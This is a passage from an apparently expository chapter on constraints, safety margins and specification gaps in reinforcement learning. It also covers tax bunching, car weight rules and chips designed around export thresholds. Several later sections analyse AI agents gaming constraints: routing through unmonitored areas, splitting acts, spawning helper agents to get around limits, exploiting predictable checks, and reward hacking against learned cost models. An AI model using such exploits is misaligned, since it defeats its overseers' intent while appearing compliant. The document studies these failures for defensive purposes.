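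A chance constraint doesn't measure the size of the excess, so the policy would still pass if its bad episodes had a cost of 2.5 million. CVaR includes the size. A policy that meets the CVaR limit in the table also has a mean cost of at most 25 and stays within 25 in at least 90 percent of episodes, though a rare episode can still exceed it.

Standard training methods constrain the expected cost, so some episodes can still go far over the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five of these methods on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean cost over all episodes was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of method and task, so the title fits only the ninth, CPO on a goal-reaching task. There, CPO's mean cost was 19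 and its worst tenth averaged 139, but it earned a reward of only 2.9, while three other methods earned about 25.

Averaging across the policies used during training can also hide overruns. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes a common measure of violation that sums the excess across episodes, so slack in one episode cancels an overrun in another. The two-route robot whose price hovers around 5 exceeds its limit by 0.5 on 37.5 percent of updates and stays 0.3 below it on the others. Over 1,000 updates, its violation on this measure is zero, but the overruns alone add up to 187.5. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that the sum of the overruns can grow in proportion to the number of episodes while the net total stays at zero.

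Guaranteeing that an agent stays within its limit calls for a different kind of policy, one that keeps track of the remaining budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can go left, which earns reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the agent may cause at most three units of damage, the best policy is to go left three times and then right. An agent that looks only at its present state can't do this, because the state is the same each time, and if it has any chance of going left, it may do so too often. The best policy still uses the whole allowance, and now does so in every episode.

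Where no damage is acceptable, the limit can be set to zero. Costs in these problems are never negative, so requiring zero damage on average is the same as requiring it with probability one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends a zero limit for dangers such as car accidents, arguing that any positive limit permits some violations and rests on an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. A zero limit would be too strict for scratched door frames. The two-route robot could not deliver at all, since even its slow route causes some damage.

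### Margins in engineering and in learning

*Constraint tightening* means imposing a stricter limit than the real one, and chemical engineers call the distance between the two limits *back-off*. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, a plant's most profitable steady state generally lies where several constraints meet, but the plant has to run some way inside them to stay safe when conditions fluctuate. The right distance depends on the disturbances, how the plant reacts and its control system. If a reactor must not exceed 200 degrees and its temperature swings by 6 degrees either way, it can average at most 194. A controller that halves the swings lets it average 197, which recovers part of the profit lost to the margin.

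Designers of machines and structures have the same difficulty. *Reliability Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2007) points out that ordinary optimization pushes a design to the limits of its constraints, leaving little or no room for errors in modeling or manufacture. *Reliability-based design* instead requires the design to meet each constraint with a chosen probability. If the errors are normally distributed, this gives the margin calculated above, so requiring a 95 percent probability of staying within 100 means limiting the estimate to 91.8. A designer who wanted the average of the worst 5 percent of cases to stay within 100 would need a margin of 10.3.

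Both calculations require someone to know how large the errors are. A program that learns by trial and error starts with almost no data, and early mistakes may do real damage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that it can still avoid violations if it begins with one *strictly safe* policy, meaning one whose cost is known to be below the limit. For every state and action, the program works with a pessimistic cost:

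$$\text{estimated cost} + \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N counts how often it has tried that action there. At first it only repeats the safe policy. Once the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost has dropped below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the program may choose any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and it takes the one with the highest optimistic reward. The optimism makes it try unfamiliar actions, and the margin shrinks as it learns.

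With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every policy the program runs has an expected cost within the limit, though single episodes can still exceed it. The guarantee can also reduce reward, and the bound on that loss is inversely proportional to the starting policy's slack, which is the gap between its expected cost and the limit. Under a limit of 0.5, a robot that starts from a policy with an expected cost of 0.4 has a bound at least three times as high as one that starts from 0.2. If a strictly safe policy is known to exist but has not been identified, a second algorithm imposes a margin that shrinks over time. Some violations occur, but their total stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts.

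*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves zero violations in a harder setting, where an adversary may change the rewards between episodes. Its method mixes a safe policy with an exploratory one, and initially assumes that the exploratory policy has the maximum possible cost. If the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and the maximum cost is 1, following the safe policy with probability 0.625 keeps the expected cost within the limit whatever the exploratory policy does.

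### Margins for language models

Many developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and the language model learns to score well on it. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores harm, and limits the average harm score of the responses. Requiring every possible response to stay under the limit makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), so many researchers settle for the average. Averaging is especially lenient here because harm scores can be negative, so nine harmless answers that score −1 offset one harmful answer that scores 9.

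*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin during training by requiring the average cost plus K times the standard deviation to stay within the limit. K is larger than a single statistical test would require, because training compares many candidate models and some look safe by luck. The procedure then tests the finished model on prompts kept out of training, and returns no model if it fails. Testing on fresh data removes the bias from selecting models that looked safe by luck, provided the developers don't keep submitting models until one passes.

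In 30 trials with a tolerated failure rate of 10 percent, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed a tenth of the time would have only a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. However, all 30 candidates passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the procedure rejects unsafe ones. The guarantee covers only the average score from the learned cost model on prompts like those in training, not the worst responses or harms that the cost model scores incorrectly.

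*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the worst responses. Its method compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's, and one version weights only the highest costs, as CVaR does. The cost model rated 97 percent of that version's responses safe, against 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the starting model. Compared with Safe RLHF, that version had a higher average cost but a better cost tail, and the reward model scored its responses as less helpful. On harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, a judge model preferred it in 29 percent of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25 percent, a gap well within the variation between training runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that maximizes average reward over the worst fraction of responses.

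### What a margin costs and what it leaves uncovered

A small margin reduces reward by roughly the margin times the shadow price, but a large margin can reduce it by far more. Tetteh and Fleming used four families of methods to tighten constraints in a navigation task with many hazards. Reward fell towards zero, while the constraint cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still over five times the budget. But in two tasks where simulated robots run under a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget and kept reward high.

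Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a policy can control its tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They concede that their evidence can't separate this from the effects of other differences between running and navigating. Even so, their explanation gives designers a reason to check how often safe episodes occur and how much reward they yield before tightening a limit.

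An optimizer also pushes up to the tightened limit. After the owner lowers the limit to 91.8, training raises the estimated damage to 91.8, so the margin has to be large enough for a robot that always operates at that level. Past records may be a poor guide to how large that is. If earlier robots averaged 70 points because they were poorly tuned, and never went over 100, their clean record is weak evidence that a robot trained up to 91.8 will stay under 100.

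Finally, a margin does not close a specification gap, and it may widen one. If the bank lowers its £60 million limit to £55 million as a safety margin, a company that reports £60 million of debt and hides £20 million can hide another £5 million. It then complies with the stricter limit but still owes £80 million.

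## How people and firms cluster at legal thresholds

Economists use tax returns and product registers to measure how people and firms cluster at legal thresholds. They look for *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favorable side of a threshold compared with a smooth distribution. The boundary theorem predicts where an optimizer will end up if a limit prevents it from doing better. Bunching data show how many real taxpayers and companies go there, and roughly how far they move.

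### Kinks and notches

*Bunching* (Kleven 2016), a review of this research, distinguishes *kinks*, where the slope of a person's options changes, from *notches*, where the level jumps. Suppose a tax takes 10 percent of incomes up to £50,000. If it takes 12 percent of only the part above £50,000, the threshold is a kink. If it takes 12 percent of the whole income once that income passes £50,000, it is a notch. Compared with a flat 10 percent tax, a person earning £51,000 pays £20 more at the kink and £1,020 more at the notch.

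At a kink, some people who would have earned slightly over £50,000 stop there because further work now pays a little less. People with higher incomes also cut back a little, and some of them end up just above £50,000, so the distribution has a spike at the threshold but no gap above it.

A notch does leave a hole. Someone who earns exactly £50,000 keeps £45,000, while someone who earns £50,500 keeps £44,440 and has worked more for it. Take-home pay gets back to £45,000 only at an income of £51,136. Between the two, a person could have more money and more free time by earning less, so economists call the range *strictly dominated*. If the rate rises from t to t + Δt at a threshold z*, the width of this range is

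$$\Delta z_D = \frac{\Delta t \cdot z^*}{1 - t - \Delta t}$$

which here is £1,000 / 0.88. Some people just beyond the range will also move down, because the small gain in pay does not make up for the extra work.

### Counting the excess

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez 2010) used the size of the spikes in U.S. tax returns to estimate how strongly reported income responds to tax rates. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012) extended the method to notches, where the hole provides a second measurement.

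The procedure starts by sorting incomes into narrow bands and counting the people in each. The analyst sets aside the bands around the threshold that bunching has visibly disturbed, fits a smooth curve to the others, and extends it through the gap. The curve estimates how many people each band would hold without the threshold. Subtracting it from the real counts gives the excess on one side and the missing people on the other. For the £50,000 notch, the figures might look like this:

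| Income band | People counted | Fitted curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £49,000–49,500 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 0 |
| £49,500–50,000 | 1,910 | 1,010 | +900 |
| £50,000–50,500 | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
| £50,500–51,000 | 690 | 990 | −300 |
| £51,000–51,500 | 830 | 980 | −150 |
| £51,500–52,000 | 920 | 970 | −50 |
| £52,000–52,500 | 960 | 960 | 0 |

The curve implies about two people per pound of income near the threshold, so an excess of 900 corresponds to an average move of about £446. The move should be larger, since even taxpayers who never change their work in response to ordinary tax rates should cut their income from as high as £51,136 to escape the notch. It falls short because many people have not reacted. Both bands between £50,000 and £51,000 lie in the dominated range and should be empty, yet 1,290 of the expected 1,990 people, about 65 percent, are still there.

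Dividing by the 35 percent who did react gives about 2,560 bunchers and an average move of £1,266. Kleven and Waseem also give a rough formula for the *elasticity*, the percentage by which income changes when the share people keep of each extra pound changes by one percent:

$$e \approx \frac{(\Delta z / z^*)^2}{\Delta t / (1 - t)}$$

It yields 0.03 here, and by their argument the true figure is even lower. A notch can therefore move many people who otherwise hardly respond to tax rates.

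The curve is the weak point because it describes a part of the distribution that nobody can observe. Kleven and Waseem chose its shape and the width of the gap so that the result looked credible, then checked how much other choices mattered. The problem is worse at a kink, because there is no hole to compare with the spike, and a natural hump in incomes would look like a response. Rounding can also create a spike at a threshold, since many people report rounded incomes and lawmakers often choose round numbers. The evidence for a response is much stronger if the spike moves when the threshold does.

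### Taxpayers at a notch

Pakistan's income tax applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. This created many notches, thresholds where the tax bill jumped, typically by 0.5 to 2.5 percent of income. Kleven and Waseem studied the records of every personal income tax filer from 2006 to 2008 and found a sharp spike in taxpayers just below every notch and fewer than expected above it. The effects were larger for the self-employed than for wage earners.

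But about 90 percent of wage earners in dominated ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Without whatever kept them there, bunching would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. The elasticities behind the bunching were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and lower for wage earners.

A 2008 reform then let wage earners choose an alternative schedule with kinks. The spikes at the old notches disappeared, and no statistically significant ones formed at the new kinks. Saez had also found no bunching at most kinks in the U.S. schedule.

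### Car makers and the weight of a car

The U.S. Gas Guzzler Tax starts at $1,000 for a car rated just under 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps to $7,700. A car rated 22.4 incurs the tax even though it burns almost the same amount of fuel as one rated 22.5. Fuel-economy labels also create thresholds because they show whole numbers, so a tenth of a mile per gallon can raise the figure a buyer sees by one. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that automakers adjusted their ratings to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the labels.

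Japanese car makers could meet a fuel-economy target by making a car heavier instead of improving its engine, because Japan sets lower targets for heavier cars. The target drops in steps as weight increases. Under the rules in force until 2010, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometers per liter, while a car at 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. Similarly, if the delivery robot's owner allowed heavier robots to do more damage, the manufacturer could meet the limit by bolting on a steel plate.

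Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, showed that car makers did add weight. Their 2014 working paper covers all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. At 1,520 kilograms they counted 3.75 times as many versions as the fitted curve predicted, an excess of 285 over eight years. The spikes were confined to the 10-kilogram band at each threshold. When the government changed the thresholds in 2009, the old spikes vanished and others appeared at the new thresholds, which is hard to explain except by the rule.

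Ito and Sallee estimated that the policy had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The average is less certain than the percentage. The data show no clear gaps below the thresholds, so Ito and Sallee had to assume that each added car at a threshold came from the step just below. At 1,520 kilograms, this assumption spreads the 285 missing versions over 25 bands, or about 11 per band, which is too few to see. The average increase would be smaller if most of the cars had started close to the threshold, and larger if some had jumped two steps.

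Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee's back-of-the-envelope estimate of the safety cost is about $1 billion a year, including roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Regulators tied the target to weight because a single target would have made makers of large cars spend far more on each liter saved than makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, a weight-based target did better than a single one when firms could not trade credits. A single target with trading did better than both, since it spread the effort across firms without rewarding heavier cars.

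### AI chips under the export thresholds

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The rule covered only chips that met two thresholds: a processing score of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for transferring data to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a slower data transfer rate. The H800, a variant of the more powerful H100, followed.

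| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 |

In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer rate test, so a processing score of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under control. To prevent workarounds, it also added limits on processing power per square millimeter, along with a lower tier of controls that began at a score of 2,400 for most large chips. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Its transfer rate, which no longer counted, rose to 900, and its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a chip run trained language models.

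That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line, she would control it "the very next day." The government didn't act on the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the chip needed a license, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. That summer the government changed course and agreed to license H20 sales.

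In January 2026, BIS raised the threshold considerably. It began to consider license applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well inside both limits. A chip's closeness to a limit is evidence of a response only if the limit came first. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, but AMD launched it in 2024, so it cannot have designed the chip around the 2026 threshold.

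### Real changes, new labels and false reports

Japanese carmakers reached a threshold by adding steel to their cars, but taxpayers can also reach one by changing only how they describe what they do. Pakistan taxed people at the lower wage-earner rates if self-employment brought in less than half of their income, and Kleven and Waseem found unusually many people just under half and unusually few just over. Some of them may have changed jobs or hours, but reporting income under a different heading is easier. Companies and their lawyers have more elaborate ways to avoid meeting a legal definition.

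Other taxpayers report false figures. At the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a U.S. subsidy for low-paid workers, Saez found bunching only among the self-employed. They report their own income, whereas employers report wages to the tax authority, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for the bunching. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in wage earners' taxable income with bunching in the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real rather than misreporting.

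Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, describes a tax threshold that makes it possible to distinguish false reports from real changes with little other evidence. Pakistani companies paid either 35 percent of profit or 0.5 percent of turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover. Each invented rupee of costs saves a company 0.35 rupees in tax while its profit is above that point, but nothing once it is below. The incentive to produce barely changes there, because the turnover tax takes only half a percent of each extra rupee of sales. A large cluster at 1.43 percent must therefore consist mostly of companies that inflated their costs until doing so no longer reduced their tax.

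The large cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax. It reappeared in 2010 at the new crossing point of 2.86 percent, after the turnover tax rate had doubled. Waseem estimates that taxing turnover cut evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. Bunching accompanied lower evasion here because companies that would have reported even lower profits stopped at the threshold.

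A regulator therefore cannot tell from a spike in reported figures alone whether harm has fallen, or by how much. To find out, the regulator needs a second measurement, such as the employers' reports, or a threshold like Waseem's, where one explanation is implausible from the start.

### People who stay where they are

Economists call whatever keeps people from their best choice an *optimization friction*. For example, changing hours may require a new job, and many taxpayers do not know where the thresholds are. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* measures frictions by the loss that people will tolerate before they adjust. This helps explain why few people cluster at kinks. A taxpayer with £51,000 can avoid at most £20 of extra tax at the kink, and the time needed to find out about it may be worth more than that.

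Inattention seems to have mattered a great deal in Pakistan. People who had filed returns before were less likely to choose a dominated income, and people who had already made that mistake were more likely to repeat it. Frictions can also keep people at a threshold. *Earnings Adjustment Frictions* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2013) studied a U.S. rule that reduces Social Security benefits for people who earn above a set amount, and found that some people continued to bunch at that amount after the rule stopped applying to them.

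By contrast, a tireless optimizer would leave the dominated range empty, respond to a £20 gain as readily as to a £1,020 one, and adjust as soon as the threshold moved. Car makers, which have many engineers and large sums at stake, already come close. Trained systems have their own frictions, such as local optima and noisy cost estimates. More computation can reduce these frictions, but it does little to help a taxpayer who doesn't know the notch exists.

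Limits that work fairly well on people may therefore do so partly because people are inattentive. In the £50,000 example, the 1,290 people left in the two dominated bands pay about £1.4 million more tax than they would if they earned exactly £50,000. A tax authority that based its budget on those returns would be counting on money it would not collect if every taxpayer consistently optimized.

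## What happens when the cost function leaves something out

Suppose the delivery robot finds a third route, through a storeroom where its owner never installed sensors. The robot earns 9 per trip on this route and the sensors record no damage, but it breaks an average of 2 points' worth of stock each time. Let c be the *written cost*, which the sensors record and the limit restricts, and let h be the *true harm*, which the owner meant to restrict.

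| Route | Reward | Written cost c | True harm h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through the hall | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, around the hall | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Storeroom | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Under a limit of 0.5, the robot gives up the slow route, because the storeroom earns more and has a lower recorded cost. If it takes the fast route with probability p and the storeroom otherwise, it earns 9 + p on average, with an average recorded cost of p. Its best choice is p = 0.5, which earns 9.5 and brings the recorded cost exactly to the limit. The true harm averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, three times what the owner allowed.

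Eventually somebody finds the broken stock. If the owner responds by lowering the limit to 0.2, the robot takes the fast route on only one trip in five and goes through the storeroom on the other four, and true harm rises to 1.8.

| Limit d | Best reward without the storeroom | Best reward with it | Gain from finding it | True harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
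| 0.2 | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Under a limit of zero, the robot would use the storeroom every time and do 2 points of harm, whereas with no limit it would always take the fast route and do 1 point.

The shadow price explains this pattern. At a price of λ per unit of written cost, an action is worth r − λc to the robot. An owner who could measure true harm would charge λh, so the robot in effect receives a discount of

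$$\lambda\,(h - c)$$

on every action. Before the robot found the storeroom, λ was 5, and the fast and slow routes were worth 5 each. At that price the storeroom is worth 9, but with working sensors it would be worth −1. With no limit, λ is zero and the fast route wins by 10 to 9. The storeroom pulls ahead once λ passes 1, so the limit itself sends the robot there.

Once the robot uses the storeroom, the shadow price falls from 5 to 1. An owner who watches that figure might conclude that safety now requires little sacrifice and tighten the limit further.

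The robot's objective, r − λc, doesn't include h, so the robot isn't seeking harm. A harmless route with the same reward and the same clean record would score just as high, so a strict limit also encourages honest improvements. Tightening the limit increases harm only when the uncounted conduct is worse than the counted conduct it replaces. If a storeroom trip did 0.7 points of harm, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce true harm from 0.85 to 0.76.

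Measuring the true harm does not help if the robot still trains on the old records. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample with a budget of zero. A safe action earns nothing, and an unsafe one earns a reward of 1 at a true cost of 1, but the learned cost model predicts zero cost for both. Real costs keep exceeding the budget, so the multiplier grows forever. But it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the policy never changes. The delivery robot would do worse, because once its multiplier rose past 1, it would switch from the fast route to the storeroom and stay there.

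Gao and colleagues found predictions that underestimated costs. These are easier to fix than a cost function that leaves something out, because the environment in their tasks recorded each cost when it occurred, so further experience could correct the predictions.

### Objectives that omit attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that omit things people care about. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Each attribute i has a floor b_i, and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C increases with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes.

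Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed capacity to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

The same argument applies to a limit. If neither the reward nor the written cost depends on the stock in the storeroom, and careful driving takes time, the robot can always make more deliveries by driving less carefully and damaging more stock.

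An attribute reaching its lowest possible value need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Attention is finite, so the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero, for a total of 16. A program that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality can first bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, the best possible. It then continues until the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero, which lowers the total to 14.1, less than at the start.

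The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss, where complete optimization of the proxy ends below any given level of utility u, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

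*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the same rise and fall with the polytope of occupancy measures. Inside the polytope, a step that raises the proxy reward can also raise the true reward, because the two rewards point in roughly similar directions. When the policy reaches a side, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

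A small error in the reward function can keep an agent from its goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent earns a large reward M for reaching a goal but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If a proxy reward also gives M/20 for a state that is useful only as a step toward the goal, the agent stays in that state forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make two strong assumptions, that every attribute competes with the others and that the robot optimizes completely. Many omissions are harmless because the omitted thing doesn't compete with anything the robot is rewarded for, and a program that stopped early could leave the recommender close to 20. The theorem is best read as a warning about omitted things that do compete with the reward, which for a delivery robot include almost anything it must slow down for.

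Two remedies provably work within the model. If the robot keeps all unmentioned attributes constant, a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly, but this requires a robot that can leave alone things nobody has listed. The person can also revise the proxy often, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the capacity they use. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, this guarantees improvement until the most important attributes matter equally by that measure. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

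### Incomplete contracts

Economists reached similar conclusions about employment and trade. A *complete contract* would fix what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and almost nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, match the reasons to problems in designing rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | The parallel for an AI designer |
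|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | The designer misses side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | So does engineering a fuller reward |
| A court could not verify some facts | No known method can make a program learn some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designer expects a third party to do so |

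They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Constraints do not remove the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

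In contract theory, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks, strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that nobody can measure. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weaker rewards for speed in a self-driving car, so that the less reliable reward for cooperative driving has more influence. This advice depends on having that second reward, because halving every reward would leave a maximizing program's choices unchanged. A teacher on weaker incentives, by contrast, still has other reasons to teach well.

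Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask what a human mover would do if the contract paid only for each box carried across a room, and a vase stood in the way. The mover would walk around it. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and a mover who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot doing the same job has only its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an aligned AI will need some way to consult these outside norms. They do not think designers can build the norms in, because they vary too much with the situation. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, nobody cares about the vase. The mover example may also be too encouraging, because companies are subject to the same courts and customs and still pay lawyers to restructure a loan until it falls outside a definition.

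### Six kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a *missing variable*. For example, Balaji and colleagues' damage score cannot register liquid because the simulator has none. A system that learns its own model of the world can also create such a gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a fact the agent needs to act safely. A model that learns only what the task requires may discard that fact.

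In other cases the measure includes the right variable but defines a category too narrowly. Nvidia's A800, for example, fell outside the first U.S. export rule because it fell short of just one of the rule's two thresholds.

An optimizer can also *split one act into several*. Since Balaji and colleagues' score doesn't count light loads, a robot can replace one hard shove with twenty gentle ones. *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent told to fill a cauldron and to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents and flood the workplace. The remedy is to limit the total, including what others do on the agent's behalf.

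An *exception* creates a loophole when an optimizer can arrange to qualify for it. Suppose the owner sensibly decides not to count damage that the robot does while swerving to avoid a person. Training may then favor routes that pass close to people, because more of the damage on those routes is exempt.

The storeroom is an example of a *sensor that the optimizer can avoid*. The blog post *Restrictions that are hard to hack* describes a child who must play quietly and knows that a parent will look in at midnight. The child makes noise until 23:59, stays silent for two minutes and starts again.

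Unpredictable checks help. If the owner inspects a random share q of storeroom trips and counts the damage found, the storeroom route's average written cost becomes 2q. At a price of 5, the route is then worth 9 − 10q, which is less than the other routes' 5 once q exceeds 0.4. If the owner inspects a random one in ten trips and counts the damage found tenfold, the average written cost equals the true harm.

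*Restrictions that are hard to hack* also suggests a way to detect such behavior. The child's two minutes of silence reveal when the check takes place because they would be pointless without it, whereas being quiet all evening would reveal nothing about the check. A designer can therefore change a restriction and see whether the behavior changes too, as economists do when they check that a spike in tax returns moves when the threshold does. The post's larger proposal was to require an AI to act in ways that reveal nothing about its restrictions, but its author later abandoned it as unpromising.

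### Learned cost models

The sixth kind of gap appears when the cost function is itself a trained model that *errs away from its training data*. Safe RLHF, the method that limits a language model's average harm score, is the standard example. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness. The cost model learned from the rankings through the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

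$$P(\text{A is more harmful than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_A - C_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, as labeled by crowdworkers. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that had exposed new weaknesses. The first cost model correctly classified 95.62 percent of its test answers as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.54 and 85.88 percent for the next two. Each model had its own test data, so the later answers were probably harder to classify, as expected when training removes the obvious harms first.

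A ranking also gives little information about how much costs differ. Suppose four robot trips truly cost 1, 2, 3 and 50, an average of 14. A model that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 8 ranks them perfectly, and the formula already gives a 99.3 percent chance that the last is worse than the third, so further comparisons hardly raise the last trip's score. If the limit on average cost is 10, the trips break it, but the model's average of 3.5 is well within it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that such errors are common because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others, which produces a few very costly trips.

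Their remedy, the *dead zone*, trains the cost model to score unsafe trips above some positive number δ instead of above zero. They prove that this raises the scores of unsafe trips and gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail than ordinary training does. They do not prove that the tail has the right weight, which depends on δ. In their benchmarks, the method fitted the true constraint better and earned more reward than its competitors.

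In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. It marked one answer as unsafe even though the answer refused to help steal government data, apparently because the refusal described the method as "dangerous and unethical". Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model passed only 94, and human experts judged 86 of those safe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labeled answers, passed 786, and the experts judged 714 of those safe. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers.

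These counts are better evidence of false alarms than of missed harm. The unsafe share of the answers each model passed was about the same, at 8.5 percent for the older model and 9.2 percent for the newer one. But false alarms also distort training, because a policy can lower its score by avoiding certain words even if its answers become no safer.

Pandit and colleagues then used their classifier to train a language model. On 120 prompts designed to defeat safety training, the model gave 14 unsafe answers, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. The same classifier also counted the unsafe answers, so the counts leave out any harms it overlooks. On a larger set of prompts, human judges rated the new model's answers less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, a real but much smaller advantage.

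### Patching one exploit at a time

When designers find a gap in the cost function, they usually add a rule against that particular exploit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this will keep failing for powerful optimizers.

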